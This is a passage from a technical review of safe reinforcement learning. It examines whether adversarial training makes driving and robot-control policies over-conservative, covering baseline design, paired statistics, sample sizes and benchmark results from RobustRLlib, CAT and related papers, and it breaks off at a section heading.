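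A cruder version needs no extra training. The tester runs the ordinary policy in a random share of episodes and the do-nothing policy in the rest, choosing the share that gives the required cost. In the CAT experiment, the rule-based policy's crash rate on logged traffic was 78% of the replay policy's. A mixture that drives with the replay policy in 78% of scenes and stays parked in the rest would match that crash rate, assuming that nobody hits the parked car, and would complete 57% of the route on average. The rule-based policy completed 62%. The closed-loop policy completed 72%, while a mixture with the same crash rate would complete 49%. A policy that does worse than the mixture is clearly over-conservative, but one that does better may be too, because a policy trained under a tighter budget should also beat the mixture.

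### Equal tuning and training

An adversary has its own parameters, such as its strength and the share of episodes in which it acts. Testing every combination of their values gives adversarial training many more attempts than the baselines get. Patterson and colleagues recommend testing the same number of combinations for every method. If one method has a single parameter tested at six values, a method with two parameters could be tested at three values of one and two of the other, which also makes six combinations.

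Trying more settings improves the best reported result even if all the settings are equally good. On 100 scenes, a crash rate near 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If errors were independent, the best of 5 equally good settings would look about 4.7 points safer than it is, and the best of 20 about 7.5 points safer. The bias from 20 settings would exceed the 6.46-point difference between the replay and closed-loop policies on logged traffic. Settings tested on the same scenes share some of their error, so the real bias would be smaller. The usual remedy is to choose settings on validation scenes and then retrain the chosen version with new random seeds.

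Tuning the baseline too little also distorts the comparison. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a new algorithm seemed much better than DQN, a standard algorithm, at landing a simulated spacecraft. But DQN was using default settings meant for another task, and it did much better after they retuned it.

Every policy should train for the same number of simulator steps, not the same number of episodes. A policy that crashes early has short episodes, while one that waits uses the full time limit, so equal numbers of episodes would give the cautious policy more experience. If the adversary learns from its own simulator steps, the tester should report those separately.

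Choosing among a policy's saved versions (checkpoints) is another way to take the best of many attempts. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that reporting the best score during training inflates results. A fair rule is to use, for every method, either the last checkpoint or the one with the highest reward among those within budget on the validation scenes. Nobody should look at the test scenes until the checkpoints are chosen.

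### Using the same scenes and seeds

All the policies should face the same test scenes, with the same random seeds for anything in the simulator that varies by chance. The tester then subtracts one policy's result from the other's in each scene and averages the differences. If the two policies' results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n scenes is

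(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n.

A scene that is hard for one policy is usually hard for the other, so the correlation ρ between their scores is usually positive, and pairing (testing both policies on the same scenes) makes the estimate of their difference more precise. When the two policies' scores have similar standard deviations, pairing has the same effect as multiplying the number of scenes by 1/(1 − ρ).

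The same formula applies to training runs that share a seed. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. In one comparison, basic income changed an index of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when treating the runs as independent. Correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. They may be much lower in adversarial training. The adversary changes the training data from the start, so two runs with the same initial weights may soon have little in common.

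Patterson and colleagues also recommend separate random-number generators for the learner and the environment. An adversary needs its own too. If all three share one, each random choice by the adversary shifts the numbers that the environment receives, and runs with the same seed no longer have the same traffic.

### How many scenes: a worked example

On logged traffic, the replay policy crashed in 19.89% of scenes and the closed-loop policy in 13.43%. Suppose these figures came from one policy of each kind, tested on separate samples of 100 scenes. The standard error of the difference would be

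√(0.1989 × 0.8011 / 100 + 0.1343 × 0.8657 / 100) = 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points. The difference of 6.46 points is about 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 16.7. If the true difference is 6.46 points, a test of this size has only about a 23% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. To raise that chance, called the power of the test, to 80%, the tester needs

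n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1989 × 0.8011 + 0.1343 × 0.8657) / 0.0646² ≈ 520 scenes per policy.

With paired scenes, the number depends on how often both policies crash in the same scene, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

| Scenes in which both policies crash | Standard error on 100 scenes | Difference in standard errors | Scenes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as if crashes were unrelated | 5.2 points | 1.2 | 520 |
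| 10% | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 240 |
| 13.43%, every scene in which the closed-loop policy crashes | 2.5 points | 2.6 | 115 |

For paired yes-or-no results, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which considers only the pairs whose outcomes differ. In the middle row, only the replay policy would crash in about 10 of 100 scenes, and only the closed-loop policy would crash in about 3. If each policy were equally likely to be the one that crashed in each of those 13 scenes, a split at least this uneven would occur 9% of the time, so the test would not rule out chance.

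### Why more training runs can't replace more scenes

Zhang and colleagues give the replay policy's crash rate as 19.89% ± 1.95%. They don't explain the ± or give the number of runs, but the figure must be an average over several passes through the 100 scenes, because a single pass would give a whole-number percentage.

Suppose the standard deviation across training runs is 1.95 points. Every run was tested on the same 100 scenes, so if those scenes were unusually hard, all the crash rates were too high, and we can't detect this from the spread between runs. If a newly trained policy were tested on 100 new scenes, its crash rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points. Variances add, so the choice of scenes contributes a standard deviation of about √(4.0² − 1.95²) = 3.5 points, and training more policies doesn't reduce it.

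Treating the published spreads as the only uncertainty would lead to far too much confidence in the comparison. On that basis, with five runs per method, the difference in crash rates would appear to be almost 7 standard errors. With unlimited training runs but separate samples of 100 scenes, it would be only about 1.3. Testing both methods on the same scenes would raise that figure by an unknown amount.

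The opposite mistake is to test on many scenarios and ignore the variation between training runs. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) compares driving policies on the same 1,000 scenarios and treats each scenario as a paired observation. This is a good way to test whether those particular policies differ, but it can't show whether retraining with the same method would reproduce the difference.

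For a test with m pairs of training runs and n scenes, the standard error of the average difference is approximately

√(a²/m + b²/n + e²/(mn)),

where a is the variation between training runs, b the variation between scenes, and e everything else. In the table below, a is 3 points and b and e are both 25. These values are invented, but they roughly fit the middle row of the previous table.

| Training runs per method | Scenes | Standard error |
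|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.5 points |

Detecting a difference of 6.46 points with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 2.3 points. A hundred training runs on 100 scenes don't achieve this, but five runs on 500 scenes do, using a small fraction of the compute.

Five runs are too few for a reliable interval. Patterson and colleagues say five are almost never enough for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. Ten runs and 500 scenes are a reasonable starting point, with more runs if some policies learn the task and others freeze.

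### Intervals over runs and scenes

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a bootstrap method for this problem while comparing language models trained from different seeds. Applied to driving policies, it works as follows:

1. Make a table of differences between the two methods, with a row for each pair of training runs and a column for each scene.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Do the same for columns.
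3. Average the resulting table, using the scenario weights.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

For the bootstrap, the tester should resample scenes separately within each kind of scenario, keeping scenes from the same recording together because they are not independent. If the training runs are not paired across methods, the tester should resample them separately for each method. According to Agarwal and colleagues, bootstrap intervals over training runs are too narrow with three runs but work well with about ten or more.

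Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to one unusual run, but it can hide over-conservatism. If six of eight runs earn 10 and two learn to stand still and earn 0, the mean is 7.5 and the interquartile mean is 10. It is useful for summarizing reward across runs when reported alongside the mean and the individual results. The mean is the better choice for cost, because the budget limits expected cost and the runs that the interquartile mean drops may be the dangerous ones.

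### A decision rule fixed in advance

A reward difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the adversary didn't reduce reward, since differences are rarely significant when the sample is small enough. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the loss is smaller than a stated margin. Chen and Pan (2026) report in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* that their method for training image generators, which sent only one in 32 training outputs to an external judge, was non-inferior to a method in which the judge scored every output.

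Before seeing any test results, the tester chooses the smallest reduction in cost that would make adversarial training worthwhile and the largest acceptable loss of reward. The tester can set the reward limit as a share of the gap in reward between the ordinary policy and the do-nothing policy. The tester then computes 95% intervals for the differences in cost and reward on the scenario mix.

| Outcome | Interval for cost reduction | Interval for reward loss |
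|---|---|---|
| Accept | Entirely above the required reduction | Entirely below the margin |
| Reject: too little safety gained | Entirely below the required reduction | Anywhere |
| Reject: too much reward lost | Not entirely below the required reduction | Entirely above the margin |
| Undecided | Any other combination | Any other combination |

Suppose the crash rate must fall by at least 3 points and route completion may fall by at most 3. With separate samples of 100 scenes, the interval for the closed-loop policy's crash reduction runs from −3.8 to 16.7. Because this interval includes values below 3, the policy can't be accepted. Its measured loss of route completion was only 0.44 points, so the interval for that loss can't lie entirely above 3. The policy therefore can't be rejected for losing too much completion either, and the outcome is undecided.

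The rule needs more scenes than a test for any difference. If both policies crash in 10% of scenes, showing a reduction of at least 3 points with 80% power takes about 850 scenes, compared with 240 for showing any reduction. If differences in completion have a standard deviation of 25 points, ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 750 scenes. Both tests must succeed, and two independent tests with 80% power will both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% takes about 1,100 scenes. These figures don't allow for variation between training runs.

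*Stateful CARS* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, gives an example of an inconclusive result. It tested six variants of a method on the same 15 tasks, with a margin of 0.10. Four failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were too wide, which the paper correctly describes as a lack of power and "not evidence of harm". Two variants of the same configuration changed reward by −0.133 and +0.133.

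A policy that passes the rule against the ordinary baseline must also earn more reward than the tighter-budget policy at matched cost, with the interval for the difference entirely above zero. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, lowering the budget achieves the same result more simply. If the adversarially trained policy fails the rule but beats the tighter-budget policy, it gives up a lot of reward for the extra safety, but the adversary is still a better way to get that safety than lowering the budget. The random baseline helps explain the result and doesn't need a separate verdict. If a tester wants verdicts from several such comparisons, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

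### The minimum table to publish

The table below shows the layout with exact values for the junction. The values apply when one episode in five is hostile, the budget is 0.05 and no policy can recognise hostile traffic. The random baseline was trained on traffic that was half hostile.

| Policy | Reward on the mix | Cost, ordinary | Cost, hostile | Cost on the mix | No-progress share | Reward of the adversarially trained policy minus this one |
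|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 75% | – |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0% | −7.5 |
| Random | 4.8 | 0.0048 | 0.095 | 0.023 | 52% | −2.3 |
| Tight (budget 0.0025) | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 75% | 0 |
| Do-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | +2.5 |

The first and fourth rows are identical, so in this example adversarial training achieved the same result as a lower budget. In a real table, every measured figure needs an interval, and the last column should use paired differences. The caption should give the number of training runs, the number and weight of scenarios of each kind, the training steps, the number of settings tried for each method, the rule for choosing checkpoints, and the two thresholds with the resulting verdict. Evaluators should also release the result of every run in every scenario, because readers can't compute paired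 intervals from averages.

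## Results from control benchmarks with perturbed environments

Few published experiments report every column of that table. Simulated robot control comes closest, because a tester can change one physical quantity while holding the rest fixed for every policy. The tester trains each policy once, freezes it, and runs it with more friction, a heavier limb, noisier sensors, delayed commands or altered actions. Plotting reward against the size of the change gives a curve for each policy, with the unperturbed setting as one point on it.

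Robust training is meant to flatten the curve of return against perturbation size. An overly cautious policy can have a very flat curve because its return is low everywhere, so a tester needs the return in the unperturbed environment as well as the slope. The tester also needs a second curve that plots cost against perturbation size.

### From the Real-World RL suite to RobustRLlib

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL suite, which adds sensor noise, delays and changed physics to standard simulated robots. It also defines safety costs, such as a cost for joints that move too fast. Safety-Gymnasium, from 2023, focuses on tasks with costs, while Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, focuses on perturbations of observations, actions, physics and rewards, and compares four robust algorithms.

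RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, provides a common interface for 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones. It has 273 perturbation configurations: 220 for the main comparison, 44 that vary how a disturbance acts, and nine for tests that apply several disturbances at once. Seven fields specify each configuration. The example in this table is a push against a hopping robot.

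| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters | Physics |
| Factor | What it changes | Force on the torso |
| Mode | How the disturbance works | Intermittent |
| Magnitude | Distance from the normal setting | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | When to draw new random values | New direction for each push |
| Schedule (optional) | When it acts | 12 steps in every 250 |
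| Seed | Makes the random draws repeatable | Any fixed number |

Another laboratory can use these fields to repeat the test exactly. No field records how often a robot would meet such a push, so the configurations don't form a scenario mix until someone adds weights for how often each one occurs.

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle tasks. Each algorithm is trained five times, and each resulting policy is tested for 20 episodes per condition. Scores are scaled so that 0 is usually the reward of a random policy and 100 that of a strong one. The conditions have four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4.

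Robust methods scored 10.3 points above ordinary ones at the mildest perturbation level and 5.1 points above them at the most severe. Several features of the comparison favour the robust methods, so their lead at the mildest level may not show that robust training does not reduce performance in conditions close to normal.

The two groups are built on different base algorithms, which accounts for some of the gap between them. One family of methods, which learns a generative model of the physics from recorded data, scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary method but only 2.5 points above its own base algorithm (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). The methods that learn by interacting with the simulator kept more of their advantage. One family gained 5.5 points over its base algorithms and another gained 6.6, and both intervals exclude zero.

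ATLA policies, which are trained against an adversary that falsifies their observations, also trained for longer than the PPO policies they are compared with (about 5 million simulator steps versus 2 million). Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's official settings, and the original ATLA experiments used the same step counts. This is reasonable for reproducing a published method, but it leaves unclear how much of the gain comes from the adversary and how much from the extra training.

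The mildest level is not held out for DR-SAC either. This method uses domain randomisation, drawing new physical parameters for each training episode. For the walking robots, it varies gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values, and the mildest tests use the two ends of that range.

The larger problem for measuring caution is that all 220 conditions differ from the normal setting, which Chen and colleagues also ran but left out of their headline averages. The main comparison also ranks policies by reward alone, so a policy that gained ten points by moving recklessly would rank higher. It omits RAMU and SPiDR, the two methods in the library that train under a cost budget.

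In the 44 configurations that vary the kind of disturbance, DR-SAC, which trains on varied physics, came first under both changed physics and delayed commands. A version of ATLA trained on falsified observations came first under both falsified observations and altered actions. A test of adversarial training that includes only the adversary's kind of disturbance can therefore miss some of the robustness gained, and make the trade-off between reward and robustness look worse than it was.

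### The drawer task

RobustRLlib measures cost separately in a smaller experiment, in which a simulated arm opens a drawer. An episode counts as a success if the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres, and as safe if the cost for straining the arm's joint limits stays below 20. Chen and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it for 128 episodes in each of 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a heavier cabinet, a more slippery handle or a longer delay.

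DR-PPO (PPO with domain randomisation) and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, so success rate alone does not distinguish them. However, SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO exceeded it in every episode.

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues that needs no adversary, also uses domain randomisation. In this experiment, it compares the next states predicted by eight simulated variants of the physics and adds to the cost where the predictions differ. This trains the policy to be cautious where the outcome depends on uncertain physics, with no extra incentive for caution elsewhere.

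On this evidence, SPiDR-PPO isn't over-conservative, since it met the budget far more often and lost no successes. The evidence is limited, though, because both methods have a success rate of 99.6%, which is close to the maximum. Success also doesn't depend on speed. An episode lasts eight seconds (480 steps at 60 steps per second), so an arm that takes seven seconds to open the drawer scores the same as one that takes two. The time taken to open the drawer would be a better measure of excess caution.

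The comparison also can't show which part of SPiDR produced the result. DR-PPO maximises reward without any cost constraint, so its objective didn't include protecting the joints. A baseline with the same randomisation and budget as SPiDR, but no penalty for disagreement, would isolate the effect of that penalty. RAMU-PPO, the other constrained method in the experiment, can't serve as this baseline because it was trained only in the normal setting.

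The share of safe episodes also does not measure average cost, which is what a budget usually limits. If the safe 84% of episodes had an average cost of 10 and the rest averaged 100, the overall average would be 24.4, above the budget of 20. A matched-cost comparison would need average costs, ideally at several budgets.

High reward also did not guarantee stability in a walking task with a simulated humanoid. The two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands.

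### What adversarial training cost when nobody attacked

RobustRLlib includes adversarial training and budgets, but not in combination. The most complete results for policies trained with both still come from a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues. They used small networks on fairly simple tasks, so their results show how large the loss could be, and current methods may lose less.

The experiment used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and the two tasks described earlier, circling and running fast between two boundaries with a speed limit. The cost limit was 5 throughout. One adversary falsified observations to raise the cost. Another falsified them to raise the reward, which can also make a policy unsafe, because any behaviour that earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit must exceed that limit.

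The table gives each policy's results without an attack. Retention is relative to the ordinary constrained policy.

| Task | Ordinary policy: reward | Ordinary policy: budget use | Retention, random noise | Retention, cost-raising adversary | Retention, reward-raising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 3% | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| Drone, running | 346 | 0% | 99% | 76% | 65% |
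| Ant, running | 703 | 26% | 99% | 88% | 85% |
| Car, circling | 447 | 26% | 96% | 60% | 61% |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 91% | 103% | 44% | 51% |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 89% | 75% | 65% | 66% |

Policies from both kinds of adversarial training kept about 70% of the reward on average, ranging from 44% to 90%. They used none of their budget on most tasks and never more than 25%. Policies trained with random noise of the same size kept at least 96% of the reward on every task except the circling ant.

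The running car's ordinary policy used only 3% of its cost budget, although in theory the best policy uses all of it. Under the reward-raising attack, the same car earned a reward of 625 at a cost of 184. If it behaved that way in 2.6% of episodes and normally in the rest, it would use the whole budget but gain only 1.7 points of reward, so leaving 97% of the budget unused lost very little reward, at least compared with this mixture.

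The car's lost reward may also be justified. Its reward mostly measures progress toward a distant target, so it is a rough guide to speed. The ordinary car probably drives just under the speed limit, and a small error in its observations puts it over the limit for most of the episode's 200 steps. The car trained against the cost-raising adversary earned 506 without an attack and 553 with one, so even under attack it stayed slightly below the ordinary car's usual 561. Its 10% loss without an attack looks like a safety margin about as large as the possible sensor error.

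Whether a policy needs that margin depends on the observation errors it faces. Liu and colleagues also tested every policy with purely random errors, which are closer to ordinary sensor noise than adversarial attacks are. The ordinary policies exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks, so some robust training was worthwhile. But the policies trained with random noise stayed within the limit on five tasks, and on all five they earned more reward than the adversarially trained policies.

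| Task, with random observation errors | Trained with random noise: reward | Cost | Trained with cost-raising adversary: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 556 | 1.0 | 501 | 0.0 |
| Drone, running | 342 | 1.2 | 261 | 0.0 |
| Ant, running | 696 | 2.0 | 613 | 0.0 |
| Car, circling | 413 | 2.1 | 270 | 0.0 |
| Drone, circling | 714 | 7.3 | 303 | 0.0 |
| Ant, circling | 144 | 3.7 | 121 | 1.4 |

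On the remaining task, the circling drone, the policy trained with random noise had a cost of 7.3. If it flew in 69% of episodes and stayed put in the rest, it would meet the limit and still earn a reward of about 491, assuming that staying put has zero cost. The adversarially trained drones earned 303 and 358. If a robot will face only random errors, adversarial training was over-conservative on all six tasks.

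That changes when a small share of episodes contains the reward-raising attack and the rest contain no errors. The policy trained with random noise exceeds the cost limit once the share of attacked episodes passes about 3% for the running car and the circling ant, 5% for the running ant and the circling car, and 15% to 17% for the drones.

Many real sensor faults fall between random noise and worst-case perturbations. A miscalibrated speedometer is wrong in the same direction all day, which is harder on a policy than noise that averages out, but its error isn't chosen to do the most harm. RobustRLlib can sample a sensor offset and hold it for a whole episode, so a tester could now fill this gap.

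### Where the costs can be matched

Liu and colleagues' figures allow a few matched-cost comparisons, because several policies had the same cost when there was no attack. At zero cost, the running drone earned a reward of 346 with ordinary training, and 263 and 226 with the two kinds of adversarial training. For the running car, the policy trained with random noise earned 557 and the two adversarially trained policies earned 506 and 498, all at zero cost. The policies can't be compared this way under attack, because their costs differ greatly and the experiment used only one budget, so there are no other versions to match.

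For the running drone, the baseline trained under a tighter budget wouldn't help much either, because the ordinary policy already has no measured cost and a lower budget gives training almost nothing to correct. A stricter definition of cost would be a better control. The tester could lower the speed limit by 10% during training, restore it for the test, and see whether the slower policy is as safe under attack as the adversarially trained one. If it is, a one-line change provides the same safety without adversarial training.

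The learning algorithm caused some of the loss in reward. On the circling car, Liu and colleagues repeated the training against the reward-raising adversary with another safe-learning algorithm, FOCOPS. The resulting policy earned a reward of 306 without an attack, against 275 for the main version, and had a lower cost under both of the strong attacks. So at least 31 of the 172 points that the main version lost did not have to be sacrificed for that level of safety. Each policy faced attacks computed for it, so the costs under attack are only roughly comparable.

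The same repetition shows how much retention depends on the baseline. Ordinary FOCOPS earned only 304 on this task, so the robust version retained 101% of its reward. The robust version retained 68% when compared with the main version's ordinary policy, which earned 447.

Despite this loss of reward, the adversarially trained policies did not always meet the constraint they were trained to satisfy. Policies trained against the cost-raising adversary exceeded the cost limit of 5 on five of the six tasks under the reward-raising attack. On the circling car, that attack led to a cost of 9.0, while the cost-raising attack led to only 1.4. A perfect cost-raising adversary would raise cost at least as much as any other attacker with the same powers, so the one used in the experiment was not the worst case. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of safety against every attack of the same size assumes a perfect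 cost-raising adversary.

### Opposite findings from 2023

Two papers from 2023 reached different conclusions about adversarial training. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) compared it with the paper's own method, RAMU, on five tasks from the Real-World RL suite. During training, an adversary replaced 5% of the policy's actions with actions chosen to raise the cost. The policies were tested without the adversary.

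RAMU replaces the adversary with a weighted average. For each recorded step, it generates five next states, as if the physics had been slightly different, and estimates the future reward and cost from each. It then averages the estimates, giving the most weight to the worst. In the main results, the weights from worst to best are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. Equal weights of 20% would give a plain average, and a weight of 100% on the worst would come close to a full adversary, so changing the weights moves the method between ordinary and worst-case training. Queeney and Benosman prove that the method is equivalent to training against an adversary that can change how likely each version of the physics is, but only within limits set by the weights.

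Each method was trained five times and tested on a range of altered bodies, such as a walking robot with a shorter or longer torso. Reward and cost in the table are relative to ordinary constrained training.

| Training | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same quantity as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
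| Domain randomisation, different quantity | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

On average, adversarial training earned slightly more reward than ordinary training and incurred half the safety cost. But Queeney and Benosman report that it was conservative on two of the five tasks, Walker Run and Quadruped Run, where it earned less reward. Higher rewards on the other three tasks can easily hide this in the average. For example, relative rewards of 0.9 on those two tasks and an average of 1.15 on the other three would still give 1.05 overall.

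The task setup suggests why the loss appeared there. For each task, the paper searched for the strictest safety rule under which an ordinary constrained policy could still earn as much reward as an unconstrained one. It found such a rule for three tasks. On Walker Run and Quadruped Run, every rule it tried reduced reward, so it used the one with the smallest gap. Extra caution sacrifices little reward when the safe way of doing a task is also the most rewarding, but much more when safety and reward conflict, as they did on these two tasks. A benchmark made up mostly of tasks without that conflict will make any robust method appear to lose little reward.

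Queeney and Benosman conclude from RAMU's higher average reward that it is less conservative than adversarial training. However, the two methods also differed in cost, and the differences are small. At RAMU's cost of 0.51, a random choice between the adversarially trained policies and those from the better version of domain randomisation would give a relative reward of about 1.06. This reduces RAMU's lead, with its reward of 1.08, from 0.03 to 0.02. Queeney and Benosman also varied RAMU's strength on the two running tasks and found that stronger settings met the budget more reliably but earned less reward. Varying the adversary's strength as well would have produced two frontiers to compare.

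The last two rows of the table show that a good result on a held-out test can depend on whether training varied the same quantity as the test. Domain randomisation did well when it varied that quantity over the middle half of the test range. When it varied a different quantity, such as friction instead of torso length, it barely improved on ordinary training.

The other paper's results are more favourable to adversarial training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) train one policy against two adversaries, one that attacks safety and one that attacks reward. They report that their method, DRAC, outperforms all its baselines by a large margin under both attacks, and also when there is no adversary.

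DRAC defines safety as having no violation in any state, rather than as a limit on the average cost of an episode. It first looks for the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does. Inside that region, the policy maximises reward and avoids only the actions that could lead out of it. Outside the region, it ignores reward and tries to keep the violation small.

A policy of this kind is cautious only near obstacles as long as the adversary is weak compared with the policy's own controls. The car from the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is approaching a wall and an adversary can weaken its braking from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/12 = 33 metres. The policy would start braking about 8 metres earlier and drive normally everywhere else. If the adversary can weaken the braking to 2 metres per second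 squared, the car needs 100 metres, and the policy would drive slowly on most city streets.

This may explain some of the difference between the two papers, since a limit on average cost doesn't specify where the policy should be careful. But DRAC's advantage without an adversary can't come from its stricter constraint, because tightening a constraint never raises the best attainable reward. The baselines must have done worse than they could have in reward, safety or both. DRAC may have benefited from more varied training, which could be tested with a baseline trained on random perturbations.

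DRAC has no cost budget, so budget use is undefined and sweeping the budget can't trace its frontier. The natural comparison is between policies with no violations. The two papers suggest that whether adversarial training makes policies too cautious depends on how strongly reward and safety conflict in the task, and on whether the method restricts the policy everywhere or only near danger, but they don't settle the question.

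### Why a sweep is not a scenario mix

Benchmarks usually weight all their settings equally, including some that robots will never encounter. Gravity at sea level varies by about half a percent between the equator and the poles, so a robot on Earth will never experience the 10% change in RobustRLlib's mildest level, let alone the 40% change in its most severe. Queeney and Benosman varied the walking robot's torso between a third and five thirds of its normal length, which is more variation than any manufacturing error will produce. These tests help show where a policy fails, but their average is a poor estimate of the reward it will earn in use.

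Liu and colleagues' running-car task shows how far a policy's average result can shift with the weight given to each test condition. They publish an average for each policy alongside the separate results, and these averages match an equal weighting of six conditions: no attack, random errors and four deliberate attacks. The table compares them with averages for an invented mix in which 90% of episodes have no errors, 9% have random errors and 1% have the reward-raising attack.

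| Training | Equal weights: reward | Cost | Invented mix: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 571 | 64.8 | 561 | 3.5 |
| Random noise | 563 | 62.1 | 557 | 1.9 |
| Cost-raising adversary | 513 | 0.0 | 506 | 0.0 |

With equal weights, the first two policies have costs more than twelve times the limit of 5, and only the adversarially trained car is acceptable. In the invented mix, all three meet the limit, and the adversarially trained car has the lowest reward.

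An equally weighted average also depends on which perturbations the designers included. In another RobustRLlib test, a policy that acts on camera images and instructions kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity and 33% under the strongest image blur. Its average would be higher with more tests like the gravity change and lower with more like the blur.

Another drawback of testing one change at a time is that real conditions change together. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest policies with several disturbances at once, using ranges from earlier work on transferring policies from simulation to real robots. Both policies fell below half their normal score, and the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did. Single-factor curves would not have shown this, nor would they show a drop in performance that appears only when a floor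 is slippery and the commands are late. Sampling all the factors together from plausible ranges is closer to a scenario mix, provided the ranges describe the robot in question.

The weights have to come from measurements of real use. Chen and colleagues began this work for the camera-guided policy by checking the physical robot's logs. The robot's delay was 83 milliseconds and the noise in its commands was 0.020 radians, both at the second of the four severity levels. The two higher levels are harsher than anything measured on that machine. With a longer log, a tester could find the whole distribution of delays and weight each level by how often it occurs.

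## Results from driving policies tested on logged traffic

Recorded traffic comes closer to a realistic scenario mix than a sweep of gravity settings, because every scene in it happened. In the original CAT experiment, training against CAT's attacks cut the crash rate on recorded traffic by about 6.5 percentage points and barely reduced route completion. But Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, with one learning algorithm and 100 test scenes. Three later papers each trained policies with CAT again as a baseline for a new method.

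Both papers with detailed results on ordinary traffic found fewer crashes after CAT training. The three papers differ on what the policy gives up in return and whether it also crashes less in dangerous scenes that no generator produced.

### CAT retrained for the SEAL test

Stoler and colleagues used the same 500 Waymo scenes as the original experiment, but replaced the TD3 algorithm with ReSkill. A ReSkill policy picks a one-second manoeuvre, or skill, learned from demonstrations, and then corrects the steering and acceleration at every step. An episode ends when the car arrives, collides, or crosses a road edge or yellow median. The published figures are medians over four training runs.

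The CAT-trained policy again crashed less often than the policy trained without an adversary. Under CAT's own attacks, it crashed in 32% of scenes, compared with 46% for the other policy. On ordinary recordings, it crashed in 15%, compared with 21%, a difference close to the original one. However, the CAT-trained policy also left the road more often, in 40% of scenes under attack compared with 22%, and in 36% of ordinary recordings compared with 28%. Both policies succeeded in 32% of scenes under attack, while on ordinary recordings the CAT-trained policy succeeded in 50% and the other in 48%.

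Some of the increase in road departures is automatic, because a car that avoids a crash keeps driving and can still leave the road. But this explains at most 14 points of the 18-point increase, even if all 14 avoided crashes per 100 scenes had ended off the road. Zhang and colleagues published no off-road rate, so the same thing could have happened in their experiment without appearing in the table.

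The harm in trading collisions for road departures depends on what the car crossed. Swerving over an empty median to avoid a head-on collision is good driving, but it counts the same as driving into a ditch in the off-road total. If cost includes only collisions, CAT training reduced it in ordinary traffic with no downside. If cost weights road departures equally, CAT training did not reduce it, because the two kinds of failure together rose from 49% to 51% of scenes.

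Even the drop in crashes disappeared on the near misses that Stoler and colleagues mined from real recordings with SafeShift, where the CAT-trained and ordinary policies both crashed in 38% of scenes. The CAT-trained policy succeeded in 24% of scenes, against 28% for the ordinary one, and left the road in 37%, against 33%. These scenes are hard partly because the tested policy replaces whichever of the two interacting road users has the higher danger score.

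With only 100 scenes, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference in success rates is about 6 points if the scenes are independent, and less if the results are paired by scene. The equal crash rates are just as uncertain, and could easily occur even if CAT training truly reduced crashes by 6 points, the reduction seen on ordinary recordings. CAT training may therefore help a little on real near misses or do some harm, but it looks unlikely to help as much as it does under its own attacks.

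The policy trained against SEAL's attackers succeeded more often and crashed less often than the ordinary policy in all five of the paper's tests, so no choice of scenario weights can reverse the ranking on those two measures. On the mined scenes, it succeeded in 38% and crashed in 29%. The paper reports a gain in success of more than 20%, which is a relative increase over the best rival in each test. The absolute increase averages about 7 percentage points.

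### Did the CAT-trained car hesitate?

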